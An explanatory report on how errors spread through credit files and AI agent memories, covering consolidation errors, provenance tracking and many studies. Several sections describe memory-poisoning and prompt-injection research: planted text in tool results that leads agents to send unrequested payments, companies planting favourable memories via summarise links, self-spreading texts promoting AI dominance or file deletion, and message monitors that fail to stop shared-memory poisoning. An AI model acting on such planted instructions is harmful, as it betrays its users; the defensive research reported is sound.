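An item that returns to a credit file may be accurate. The CFPB alleges that in 2019 and early 2020 Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed tradelines instead of investigating them on time, then processed the disputes and put some of the information back. Some of those debts may have been real, so putting them back would not always have made the file less accurate, though doing so without the required steps could still break the law.

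The rate may have changed since the FTC measured it. In 2015, more than 30 states reached a settlement with the three bureaus that required reforms, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019). Those reforms might have reduced reinsertion, but the CFPB's later findings about Equifax suggest that the problem with sold debts remained.

Complaint numbers can't settle the question. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints about all kinds of financial companies in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for misusing the system. A rise in complaints could therefore reflect more errors, more awareness or more attempts to remove true debts. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports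 that the agency said in August 2026 that it would stop publishing people's written accounts of their complaints. Researchers had been able to search those accounts for debts that came back under a new collector's name.

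## What happens to a wrong entry inside an AI agent's memory?

An AI agent's memory is mostly text, and a language model may reword, shorten or merge that text each time it updates the store. A wrong entry can therefore change over time, whereas a wrong balance in a credit bureau's file usually stays the same because it is stored in a fixed field. The model's edits can remove a mistake, but they can also turn it into a firmer claim than anyone made.

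*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gives a small example that covers most of the steps. During a long chat, somebody mentions that a colleague called Alice is now an admin, which is true at the time. Her employer later reduces her to a viewer, with fewer rights, but this comes up only in a conversation that the memory system never receives. An agent that controls access then has to decide on Alice's requests using only the stored memory, which is out of date.

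### What the system writes down

After a conversation or a task, the memory software usually has a language model pick out what to keep. A wrong statement may never be stored, because these systems leave out a lot. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, listed the facts a memory system should keep, and compared the list with what each system stored. In the shorter of the test's two versions, five systems kept between 15 and 74 per cent of the facts.

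Saving conversations to memory also creates new errors. One user said a fascination with parrots had made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the system recorded that the user dislikes parrots. In other conversations, the assistant mentioned a false detail, such as the wrong name for a friend, and the user did not confirm it. The five systems stored between 19 and 55 per cent of these details as facts about the user.

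The system that kept the most true facts also stored the most false details, and the one that kept the fewest true facts stored the fewest false details. Some of the apparent resistance to error therefore comes from storing very little. The researchers planted the false details in the conversations, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

The systems were also bad at recording changes. Six of them recorded between 5 and 62 per cent of the changes correctly and missed nearly all the others, mainly because they had never stored the earlier fact. In those cases the missed change leaves a gap in the memory rather than a stale record.

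Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned the remark about Alice in Kwon's example into a flat statement in all four test conversations, with nothing to show that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation as the remark, both products stored Alice as a viewer and the agent wrongly granted no requests. These tests are tiny and hand-built, but a related one supports the explanation, because a store that kept the speaker's original words never turned a tentative remark into a fact.

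Doubt about a claim seems to survive compression better if the system stores it separately from the sentence stating the claim. In a follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two ways, once with the doubt as an aside in brackets and once with labelled fields for the source and degree of certainty. A model then compressed each version to fit a tight word limit. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30 per cent of the labelled versions and 14 per cent of the bracketed ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. Making the aside longer did not help. The doubt was often lost even from the labelled versions, because at these limits the model either dropped the whole claim or kept it as plain fact.

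### What merging does to it

Many systems keep processing an entry after storing it. They combine it with similar entries or replace a group of entries with a general lesson. Researchers call this consolidation. *TRUSTMEM*, a 2026 paper on training models to consolidate more reliably, sorts the errors into omission (the model leaves something out), corruption (it alters something) and hallucination (it makes something up).

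Consolidation can damage a memory even when all its inputs are correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could always solve without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update a written set of lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only a little over half of the puzzles. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of refreshing them. Both cases used the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

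The researchers repeated the test ten times with 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. With the consolidated memory, average success fell from 58.5 to 38.5 per cent, and the model failed all ten attempts at 13 of the puzzles.

When a model rewrites the lessons in its memory, it can group problems that look alike but need different methods, or fit a lesson too closely to the few cases it has seen. It can also drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. Suppose an agent learns to restart one particular old server when an upload fails. If a rewrite omits which server, the agent will start restarting all of them. Protein labels went wrong in the same way when they lost the word "superfamily". Later rewrites start from the faulty text, so the mistake tends to stay. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term self-consistency bias for false claims that survive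 repeated rewrites.

More capable models do not avoid the problem, though they may still gain from having a memory. When Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their own memory, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 with it, and fell to 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 per cent to 58, then fell to 48, which was still better than having no memory.

Agents allowed to keep, delete or merge the original cases mostly kept them, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to merge everything. Keeping the originals is a good default for now, but the store grows with every task, so the agent eventually has to summarise or delete some of them.

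### Planted entries outside the laboratory

Some companies deliberately try to plant entries in the memory of other people's AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct attempts over 60 days in a review of links in email traffic. The attempts came from 31 real companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Typically, a web page had a button offering to summarise the page with an AI assistant, and the button's link also included an instruction to remember the company favourably.

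Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. We need experiments to find out what a planted entry does once it is in a memory.

### One planted text in five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks each. The agent did office work, planned trips, made bank payments and used a workplace chat. The researchers added the planted text only once, to something a tool returned to the agent, usually during the first task. The text was meant to make the agent do something the user never asked for, such as send a small payment to a stranger.

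The results below come from the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, with ordinary planted text and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. "Stored" includes rewordings and recognisable fragments.

| Memory system | What the agent gets back | Stored (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Acted on (% of later tasks) | Acted on at least once (% of runs) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | Session notes and their linked neighbours | 99 | 90 | 21 | 46 |
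| Memora | Extracted facts and the sessions behind them | 98 | 86 | 20 | 39 |
| Letta | Core memory in every task, plus search results | 99 | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61 | 57 | 8 | 15 |
| Graphiti | Relations from a linked graph | 98 | 33 | 8 | 25 |

In 21 to 25 per cent of runs, the agent also followed the text during the task in which it first appeared. The table excludes those cases because they would have happened without any memory.

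Four of the systems nearly always stored the text, so the differences between them arise after storage. A-MEM saves each session as a note that can keep much of the original wording, which gives a later search plenty of text to match. Memora extracts facts but also keeps the session they came from. In one run, its search found only harmless facts, but a link from one of them brought in the session with the planted text.

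Graphiti keeps whole sessions too, but it also converts them into a graph of people, things and relations, and its search returns only the relations. In one banking run the researchers examined, the stored session contained the planted text word for word, but the search results didn't contain it. Mem0 often lost the text before storing it, probably because the model that extracts facts didn't treat it as a fact.

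Letta includes a small core memory in every task, whatever the topic. The planted text had an effect in only 17 per cent of runs but in 15 per cent of all later tasks, so the agent must have acted on it repeatedly in the runs where it had an effect. You would expect this pattern if only some of the planted text reached the core memory. These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the systems also differ in how many results they return and Yang and colleagues compared them as complete products.

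When the agent retrieved the text, it acted on it in only about a quarter of tasks with four of the memory systems, and in 14 per cent with the fifth, Mem0. When the researchers refined the text for each system, the share of later tasks affected rose in all five, by 2 to 31 percentage points.

How often the agent received the refined text and acted on it also varied with the model. When GPT-5.6 Luna ran the agent and the memory, Letta supplied the text in 72 per cent of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 46 per cent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent.

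### Did the original stay, or did it spread?

Yang and colleagues separated persistence from propagation by comparing the memory just before and just after the system stored the task with the planted text. They counted any entry with planted text that the system created or changed at that point as an original. They attribute the text's reappearance to persistence if a later search returns only originals, and to propagation if it returns entries that picked up the text during later tasks.

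Of the tasks where ordinary planted text came back, 60 to 82 per cent involved only original entries, depending on the system. Another 1 to 8 per cent involved only newer entries, and 13 to 32 per cent involved both. The text therefore came back more often through originals that had stayed in memory, but 18 to 40 per cent of these tasks involved newer entries, which would have remained if the original had been deleted.

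MemoryDojo may understate how often propagation happens in some products. After each task, it removes the retrieved memories from the task record before passing that record to the memory system, so their text spreads mainly when the agent repeats it or acts on it. A product that stored the agent's whole input would copy the text every time it was retrieved.

The effect was weaker when the memory held more. The researchers ran 31 sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, both with and without about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

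| Memory system | Retrieved, without and with history (% of later tasks) | Acted on, without and with history (% of later tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 70 → 38 | 8.2 → 4.7 |
| Memora | 74 → 44 | 8.4 → 5.3 |
| Letta | 56 → 8 | 14.3 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38 → 19 | 6.4 → 2.6 |
| Graphiti | 13 → 5 | 2.7 → 1.5 |

The systems stored the planted text about as often as before, but it was now one of many entries a search could return. Letta changed most, perhaps because the earlier conversations had already shaped what went into its core memory. The history did not make the other systems safe. With Memora, the agent still acted on the planted text at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

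### Why an agent believes what it retrieves

Confident wording seems to matter more than the source. Kwon gave five models the false statement that Alice is an admin. When it was worded as a flat statement, all five wrongly granted 81 per cent of the requests, and they did the same when it was falsely attributed to a "system of record". When it was worded as a rumour, four of the models granted none. Rewriting the original remark matters so much because it removes the words that would have made the agent hesitate.

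A note that the memory was unverified reduced wrong decisions on some models and had no effect on others. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped all wrong decisions, but the agents then referred every request to a human, even when the memory was right.

Giving the agent a second source worked much better. When it could also look Alice up in a staff directory, the three models Kwon tested made every decision correctly. The directory in this test was always right and did not get its information from the agent's memory. A directory that had copied the same mistake would have confirmed it, just as a furnisher whose own records are wrong confirms a false debt to a credit bureau.

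### Learning from its own mistakes

After the agent acts, it may save what it did as an example for next time. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when these saved examples contain unintentional errors. One of their agents answers questions about health records by writing code, another plans the path of a self-driving car, and a third identifies attacks on a network. Each retrieves similar past tasks and uses the earlier answers as a guide.

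The closer a new task was to a stored one, the more the new answer resembled the old one. This helps if the old answer was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and then store the result as another example. The table shows how often each agent succeeded under different rules for what to save and delete.

| Rule for the memory | Health records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
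|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Save nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Save every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Save runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, and delete entries that lead to poor results | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Save runs that pass a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, and delete entries that lead to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

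Saving every run was worse than learning nothing, and clearly worse for two of the agents. To check whether the stored errors were to blame, the researchers gave the driving agent the same past tasks with the correct answers filled in, and it immediately did better. The gap between the two versions grew over time when the agent saved every run, or every run that the language model approved.

The deletion rule removes an entry if the agent has used it several times and the results were poor on average. Nobody needs to know why the entry is bad, but the rule does need a reliable judge of the results. It helped all three agents when results were checked against the right answer. It made two of them worse when a language model was the judge, because the model's judgments sometimes caused good examples to be deleted. An agent in ordinary use rarely has the right answer to check against, so a company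 should not expect to match the best rows in the table.

Deleting entries that the agent rarely retrieves is easier and mostly harmless. It cut the health-records agent's store from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering the agent's success rate.

### When the store tips over

A store that an agent both reads and writes can drift towards truth or error, depending on how much of it is false at the start. Suppose an agent reads three entries at random from a large store and adds a new one that agrees with the majority. If 60 per cent of the store is false, about 65 per cent of the new entries will be false, so the false share rises. If 40 per cent is false, only about 35 per cent of new entries will be, and the false share falls.

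Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested real models in a loop of this kind, using a store from which nothing is ever deleted. Some recovered even when 90 per cent of the store was false at the start, because models can also draw on their existing knowledge. Most runs ended either largely clean or largely false. Only 8 of 220 finished between these two groups, compared with about 45 if the results had been evenly spread, so an average over the runs describes almost none of them.

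A filter that accepted a new entry only if it agreed with the existing ones made things worse. It raised the share of false entries above 99 per cent for every model, because it protected the majority view, which was wrong. Checking protein labels against their neighbours fails for the same reason once an error is common.

The paper makes no claim about how often this happens in real products. Most of the facts were invented, and the agent read entries at random. When it picked them by similarity instead, as most products do, the share of runs that ended up mostly false changed by 50 percentage points.

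### Why deleting the bad rule may not be enough

An agent can also relearn a mistake after someone deletes it from memory. Suppose the agent tries a piece of software once, fails, and stores the rule that the software never works. It then avoids the software in its next twenty tasks. If someone deletes the rule and the agent later draws new lessons from those tasks, it will find no case in which the software worked and may well write the same rule again.

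Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose keeping the records of past tasks but not the lessons drawn from them. The agent works out fresh guidance when a task needs it and discards it afterwards. In tests of two models on simulated household tasks and online shopping, discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four comparisons. On the household tasks, Llama 4 Scout's success rate was 27 per cent with stored guidance and 55 per cent without it, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only about 3 points, from 93 to 96.

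The comparison shows that stored lessons did harm in these tests, but not how much of that harm came from mistakes the agent had relearned. Wang and colleagues have only a statistical association between earlier faulty rules and later ones as evidence on this. Their design doesn't rule out relearning, since the agent still keeps the records of tasks in which it followed bad guidance and can draw the same wrong conclusion from them again.

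## How does a wrong entry pass from one AI agent to another?

At Ruth Bakker's bank, the customer-service agent's note about an impostor reached the fraud agent through a shared store. Agents can also send each other messages, or write documents that other agents later find by searching. These routes differ mainly in who has a chance to notice the mistake.

### Stores, messages and documents

In a shared store, the agent that wrote an entry has usually finished its job by the time another agent reads it. The second agent gets a sentence or two without the conversation behind them, and it has nobody to ask. It might notice that the entry contradicts another record, such as one of a call last week in which Bakker passed an identity check. Otherwise, whoever runs the store is best placed to find the error, provided the software logs which agents wrote and read each entry.

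When an agent receives a message, the sender is still running, so the recipient can ask for evidence before acting. A person reading the message log can also see when a claim first appeared and who accepted it. These checks are often possible only for a short time, because the agents may keep only their conclusions once the session ends.

An error in a shared document can reach agents that start work long after the document's author has finished. Many readers could spot it, including people, who are more likely to open a report in a shared folder than to browse an agent's memory. But nobody may be assigned to check old reports, and a search returns reports that match the query, whether or not they are correct.

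One mistake can spread by all of these routes. The fraud agent reads the note in the store and messages the agent that handles cards. That agent then files a report in a shared folder.

### Three reports and one source

Suppose three of the bank's agents read the note about Bakker. The card agent blocks her card and records a suspected impersonation. The loans agent rejects her application and records the same reason, and the agent that sorts the post flags her letters. A fourth agent has to decide whether to close her account. It finds reports from three departments and counts them as three sources, but all three repeat one note, which is based on another woman's date of death. This is false corroboration, in which copies of one claim look like agreement between independent sources.

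The miscount can make a large difference. Suppose the fourth agent starts with even odds that there is an impostor, and a report of impersonation is four times as likely if there is an impostor as if there isn't. One report raises the probability to 80 per cent. Three independent reports would raise it to 64/65, or about 98 per cent. Three repetitions of one note add no evidence to the original, so the correct figure is still 80 per cent.

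Biologists could recognise copied protein labels by a shared spelling mistake. But language models usually reword what they read, so the three reports about Bakker may have no phrase in common. The fourth agent can count the sources correctly only if each report names the note it came from.

### How far planted entries get in a shared store

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied planted entries that reach agents the attacker never contacted. Eight agents worked on each task over three rounds, and an attacker controlled three of the agents. The attacker could not access the other agents' private memories. But the system moved some private entries into shared memory as useful experience, and any agent could then retrieve them, even if it had never exchanged a message with the agent that wrote them.

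The main measure of damage is the share of the honest agents' final answers that drew on a planted entry and failed the task. With no defence, this share ranged from 21 to 51 per cent across five sets of tasks when the agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, and from 29 to 84 per cent on gemma-4-31B. The planted entries reached at least this share of answers, since the measure excludes agents that received one and still succeeded. The figures may overstate the harm, because some of the tasks would have failed anyway.

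The damage also grew as the agents kept working. In a larger test with 30 agents, it affected 21.7 per cent of answers in the first round and 26.5 per cent in the third.

The move from private to shared memory seems to be the critical step. The researchers built a guard that checks an entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves into shared memory and when another agent is about to reuse it. In a test of memory for long conversations, the full guard kept damaged answers to 0.9 per cent. Removing the check on moves into shared memory raised that to 14.5 per cent, and removing any other single check did less harm. The guard also received feedback after each task on whether the answer was right, which a company would often not have.

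Monitoring the agents' messages did not reliably limit the damage. Xiong and colleagues adapted six existing defences that look for suspicious communication. On general-knowledge questions, these cut the damage from 51 per cent to between 6 and 11 per cent with the Qwen model. With gemma-4-31B, the damage started at 75 per cent, and none of the six brought it below 74 per cent.

### A preference that outlives its evaluator

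A shared store can also pass on a fault that nobody planted. Developers often use an evaluator, a person or program that scores an agent's answers, to decide which answers to keep. If the evaluator prefers long answers, the store fills with them. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether a later agent picks up this preference from the store when its own evaluator doesn't share it.

An agent wrote four answers to each question, and the one that the biased evaluator scored highest went into the store. A second store held answers chosen by an unbiased evaluator. Liu then gave a new agent access to one store or the other and compared the scores of its answers:

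$$\Gamma = W_1(\text{scores with the biased store},\ \text{scores with the clean store}).$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount you would have to shift one set of scores to turn it into the other. $\Gamma$ would be 3 if the biased store raised every score by 3, and 0 if it made no difference. Liu doesn't give a unit, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing conditions.

For the preference for length, $\Gamma$ was 13.18 on an older model, DeepSeek V4-Chat, when the store kept the answers without loss. $\Gamma$ fell to 2.03 when a language model summarised the answers first, probably because a summary shortens a long answer. Summarising therefore weakened this fault, although it damages many other memories.

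Liu found no contagion on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro, or in a single run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Liu also tested an evaluator that preferred answers with phrases such as "studies show". That preference did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. An earlier exploratory run had produced a high value, but Liu could not reproduce it.

A preference might spread because the stored answers are long, or because the search tends to pick the biased ones. Liu isolated the effect of content by having the agent retrieve stored answers at random. To isolate the effect of retrieval, Liu had a model rewrite the answers to remove the bias, and the agent searched them as usual. Content mattered slightly more than retrieval. Liu's claim that content "dominates" overstates this result, since the two effects were similar in size.

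Liu also mixed biased and clean answers in different proportions:

| Share of biased answers in the store | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\Gamma$ for length | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

The lowest share of biased answers tested, 20 per cent, had an effect. Liu accurately describes this as "no observed safe threshold", but a lower share could still be safe. A straight line through the first two values reaches zero effect at about 11 per cent, but a curve that reaches zero only when the store contains no biased answers fits equally well.

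The effect at 20 per cent is also small compared with the variation between experiments. The paper reports $\Gamma$ for a biased store as 6.8, 9.7 and 13.2 in different places. For the two models that showed no contagion, even a completely biased store made no measurable difference.

### When the rest of the group is wrong

When agents exchange messages, several at once can pressure another to accept a wrong claim. Two studies from 2026 compare this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

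*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, February 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first alone, then after a conversation in which other agents all argued for the same wrong option. In one version, these agents had no particular roles. In another, one introduced the false answer, one invented details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

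After talking to the ordinary group, the models gave wrong answers to between 15 and 69 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The group with assigned roles was more persuasive for nine of the 13 models. GPT-5, for example, abandoned 27 per cent of its correct answers after talking to the ordinary group and 31 per cent after talking to the group with assigned roles.

To see whether the error lasted, the researchers had the model summarise the conversation and then answer again alone, with only the summary. For the ordinary group, 12 of the 13 models now gave up fewer correct answers than straight after the conversation. GPT-5's figure fell to 3 per cent. But Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 62 to 85 per cent, so a summary can also make things worse. (For the group with roles, the paper's two measures of the lasting effect contradict each other for several models, including GPT-5.)

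Extra training and instructions to check sources reduced the effect by an average of 74 per cent. But the agents in this test were all trying to mislead, whereas most agents that pass on a wrong entry treat it as correct.

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the more ordinary case in which no agent has been told to deceive. Three agents debated a question after one or more of them had read a false passage. The researchers compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that never talked to each other, where the same number had read the passage.

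When only one of the three agents had read the false passage, debating was no better than voting. On moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate ended in a vote. Two agents that haven't seen the passage can outvote the third, but in a debate the third may persuade one of them. When the agent that had read the passage disagreed with the others, they adopted its answer no more often than that of any other agent that disagreed with them, but it disagreed much more often.

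When two or all three agents had read the passage, two of the three models tested did up to 24 points better by debating. The agents could correct one another, presumably because they still had their own knowledge to draw on. This is good evidence that agents can catch errors by checking one another, although debate helped only when most of them had started from false information. The test was also hard, because the debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading.

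### Articles that remain after the author leaves

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the October study of the Mandela effect, combined messages, private memories and documents. One agent promoted a false claim to five honest ones over ten rounds. All six could search a small simulated web, where the promoter and any honest agent that accepted the claim published articles.

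When asked directly about 540 invented claims, with no other information, the ten models accepted at most 9 per cent of them. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 34 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could message one another. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35 per cent, GPT-5.5 50 per cent, and Qwen3-32B 94.5 per cent.

To find out which route mattered most, they switched the routes on and off for one model, Qwen3-8B:

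| What the honest agents could use | Claims accepted (%) |
|---|---:|
| Private memory only | 6.6 |
| Messages only | 27.5 |
| Messages and private memory | 29.8 |
| Web search only | 85.0 |
| All three | 84.4 |

Documents were the main reason the false claims were accepted, but the experiment's design favoured them. Every claim was about something that doesn't exist, such as a seventh member of the pop group IVE, and the background pages never mentioned it. A search could therefore return articles that supported the claim but none that contradicted it. Accepting a plausible claim on that evidence is an understandable mistake. It is more worrying that the four Qwen models also accepted 82 per cent of the impossible claims, including some that break a law of physics or a mathematical definition.

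Acceptance stayed high even when the honest agents never published anything, so the promoter's own articles were enough to produce it. When honest agents could publish, those that believed a claim wrote more articles about it, which added false corroboration. The experiment therefore shows how copies can build up, but not that the extra copies caused the high acceptance.

Removing the promoter halfway through changed acceptance five rounds later by less than one percentage point on the two models tested, because the articles and memories were still there. On Qwen3-8B, adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84 to 57 per cent, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 28 per cent. A general reminder to think independently reduced it only to 80 per cent.

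### Text that tells its reader to pass it on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied planted text containing a request that each agent spread it further. To produce this text, they had a language model rewrite candidates over many generations and kept the versions that spread best.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a software project. One had the planted text in its instructions and could only message the others. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea by the end. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread with nearly every model. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread with Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one teammate, the idea rarely reached the rest.

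A second experiment tested longer chains, of up to ten steps. At each step, two agents exchanged messages and then lost the conversation, keeping only their files. An infected agent then met a new one. The text often changed as it spread. In one chain, a message about the agents' dependence on American technology turned into a note about their dependence on the Linux software they ran on. The note had lost the political content but still spread. Versions that told agents to copy the text word for word changed much less.

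Some of the planted texts also asked for an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting files. How well these spread depended on where the agent saved them. If the agent saved the text in a file that the software loads at the start of every session, it infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. If it saved the text in any other file, it did so only 17 per cent of the time, mainly because it never mentioned the text. For the number of infections to keep growing, each infected agent would have to meet at least two others in the first case and six in the second.

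Agents became almost completely immune to self-spreading ideas when the file loaded in every session included a short warning about them. Some warned agents even persuaded the sender to delete the text. The warning worked much better than Yu and colleagues' general reminder, probably because an instruction to copy something is easy to recognise, whereas an invented pop singer looks much like a real one. In the debates that included false passages, a one-sentence warning recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents voted.

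The text spread less well outside these settings. Agents with a task to do often forgot to pass it on, and agents that believed they were on a social network trusted it less. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built an imitation social network, their usual breeding method produced nothing that spread. An honest mistake, such as a wrong date of death, should spread even less because it contains no instruction to copy it.

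### Does a coordinator stop errors?

Developers can also try to contain errors by organising the agents differently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, planning and programming. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks what comes back. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

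The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler measure, the team's rate of failed tasks divided by the single agent's, which is about 1.1 to 1.3. Recalculating it from their average success rates gives slightly lower values for most teams.

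| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Failures relative to one agent | Published amplification of errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The independent agents never exchanged messages, so the figure of 17.2 can't measure errors passing between them. Their weakness was that nobody compared their results. The published amplification figure also didn't predict how well a team performed once the researchers had accounted for other factors.

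Teams in which a coordinator or other agents reviewed the work made factual errors 22.7 per cent less often on average than a single agent, while independent teams made them 4.6 per cent more often. Yet the teams that checked their work completed about as many tasks as the single agent. All the arrangements had the same computing budget, and a team uses part of it for coordination. Coordination helped in financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at once, and a centralised team completed 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 35 per cent for one agent. In planning, where each step depends on the one before, the centralised team completed 28 per cent and the single agent 57 per cent.

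Kim and colleagues did not test a shared memory, and their results may not carry over to one. Their coordinators mostly caught slips that one agent made during a task and another could see. If a coordinator at Bakker's bank compares the fraud report with the customer-service note, it will find that they agree. Independent agents would do no better if they all read the same note. To catch this error, at least one agent would have to check something that doesn't come from the shared memory, for example by asking Bakker to visit a branch with her passport.

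## Can a system tell which records came from the bad one?

Suppose Ruth Bakker goes to her branch with her passport, and an employee confirms that she is alive. Deleting the date of death from her customer file takes a minute. But the bank also holds a fraud-risk score, a note about an impostor and several departments' reports that repeat the note, and none of them mentions the date. To find them, the bank needs to know what went into each record.

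*Provenance* is information on where a record came from and what it was derived from. The four details that matter most for repairs are the source that supplied the statement, the time of the entry, the person or program that wrote it, and the earlier records used as its inputs. If a funeral home reported the wrong death, the registry can use the source to find other reports to recheck. It can use the time to see whether an entry predates a correction, and the writer's name to find other entries that may contain the same mistake.

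Those three details would not lead the bank to its own fraud report, because an AI agent wrote it long after the clerk's typing error. The report is connected to the error through its inputs, since it drew on the note, which drew on the customer file. A derived record normally lists what it came from, but a repair starts with the bad record and has to find everything that used it, so the store needs an index that works in both directions.

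Information about where a record came from or why it was changed is easy to lose. The Dutch tax authority moved about 100,000 suspicions into its fraud database without a traceable origin, and American officials often deleted false death records without noting the reason.

### A standard vocabulary

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, offers a common way to record provenance using three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a record. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears responsibility and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, including an AI agent. At Bakker's bank, the nightly scoring run is an activity that uses the customer file and generates a risk score, and the bank is the responsible agent.

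The standard distinguishes between using something and deriving something else from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. The standard doesn't explain how to tell the two apart in practice, and treats derivation as "determined by unspecified means".

### Provenance as algebra

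An ordinary database can tell which records came from the bad one, because it derives records by fixed rules. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) shows how to write these derivations as algebra. Each input record gets a letter. You multiply the letters of records that a rule needs together, and add the terms for alternative ways of reaching the same result.

Suppose the bank freezes an account if it shows purchases after the customer's death, or if the customer reports a stolen card. Let $x$ be Bakker's date of death, $y$ a grocery purchase after that date, and $z$ a report from Bakker that somebody has stolen her card. The provenance of the freeze is

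$$xy + z.$$

Setting $x$ to 0 shows what happens without the date of death. The first term disappears and $z$ remains, so the freeze is still justified. A fraud flag that depends only on $xy$ becomes 0, and the bank should withdraw it.

A list of inputs would not be enough to tell which results still hold when a record turns out to be false. In an example by Green and colleagues, a query produces two results that both have the inputs $r$ and $s$. The polynomials describing how they were derived are $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$, where $2r^2$ means that there are two ways to reach the result by using $r$ twice. If $r$ is false, the first polynomial becomes 0 and its result no longer holds, but the second becomes $2s^2$, so its result still does.

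The polynomial also shows false corroboration. If three departments' reports about Bakker are all based on one note, $n$, their combined support for the claim is $3n$, and removing $n$ leaves no support. If the three reports were independent, their support would be $n + p + q$, and removing $n$ would still leave $p + q$.

Bakker's bank and the credit bureau import from each other, creating a loop in which each copy could be used to justify keeping the other. Green and colleagues count only derivations that lead back to an original input. A loop can produce infinitely many of these, one for each trip around it, in which case the polynomial becomes an infinite sum. But if both copies came from the population register, every term contains the register's entry, so setting that entry to 0 removes both copies.

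In slides from the same year, Green and colleagues name two uses for the method: deciding what data to trust and carrying a deletion through to derived data. It suits both because the database can compute a polynomial once and put in new values when somebody discovers a mistake. However, the basic method covers only rules that select, combine or merge records. It does not cover a rule that depends on a missing record, like HMRC's inference that a family had emigrated because nobody had recorded their return. It also does not cover averages like those in the Robodebt scheme.

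### A summary has no formula

The method fails when a language model writes the derived record. Suppose an AI agent retrieves ten notes and summarises them in one sentence. Its software can log which notes were in the context, but no rule specifies how they produced the sentence. The sentence may be based on one note, a blend of four, or only what the model learned in training. The log doesn't show which notes, if any, affected it.

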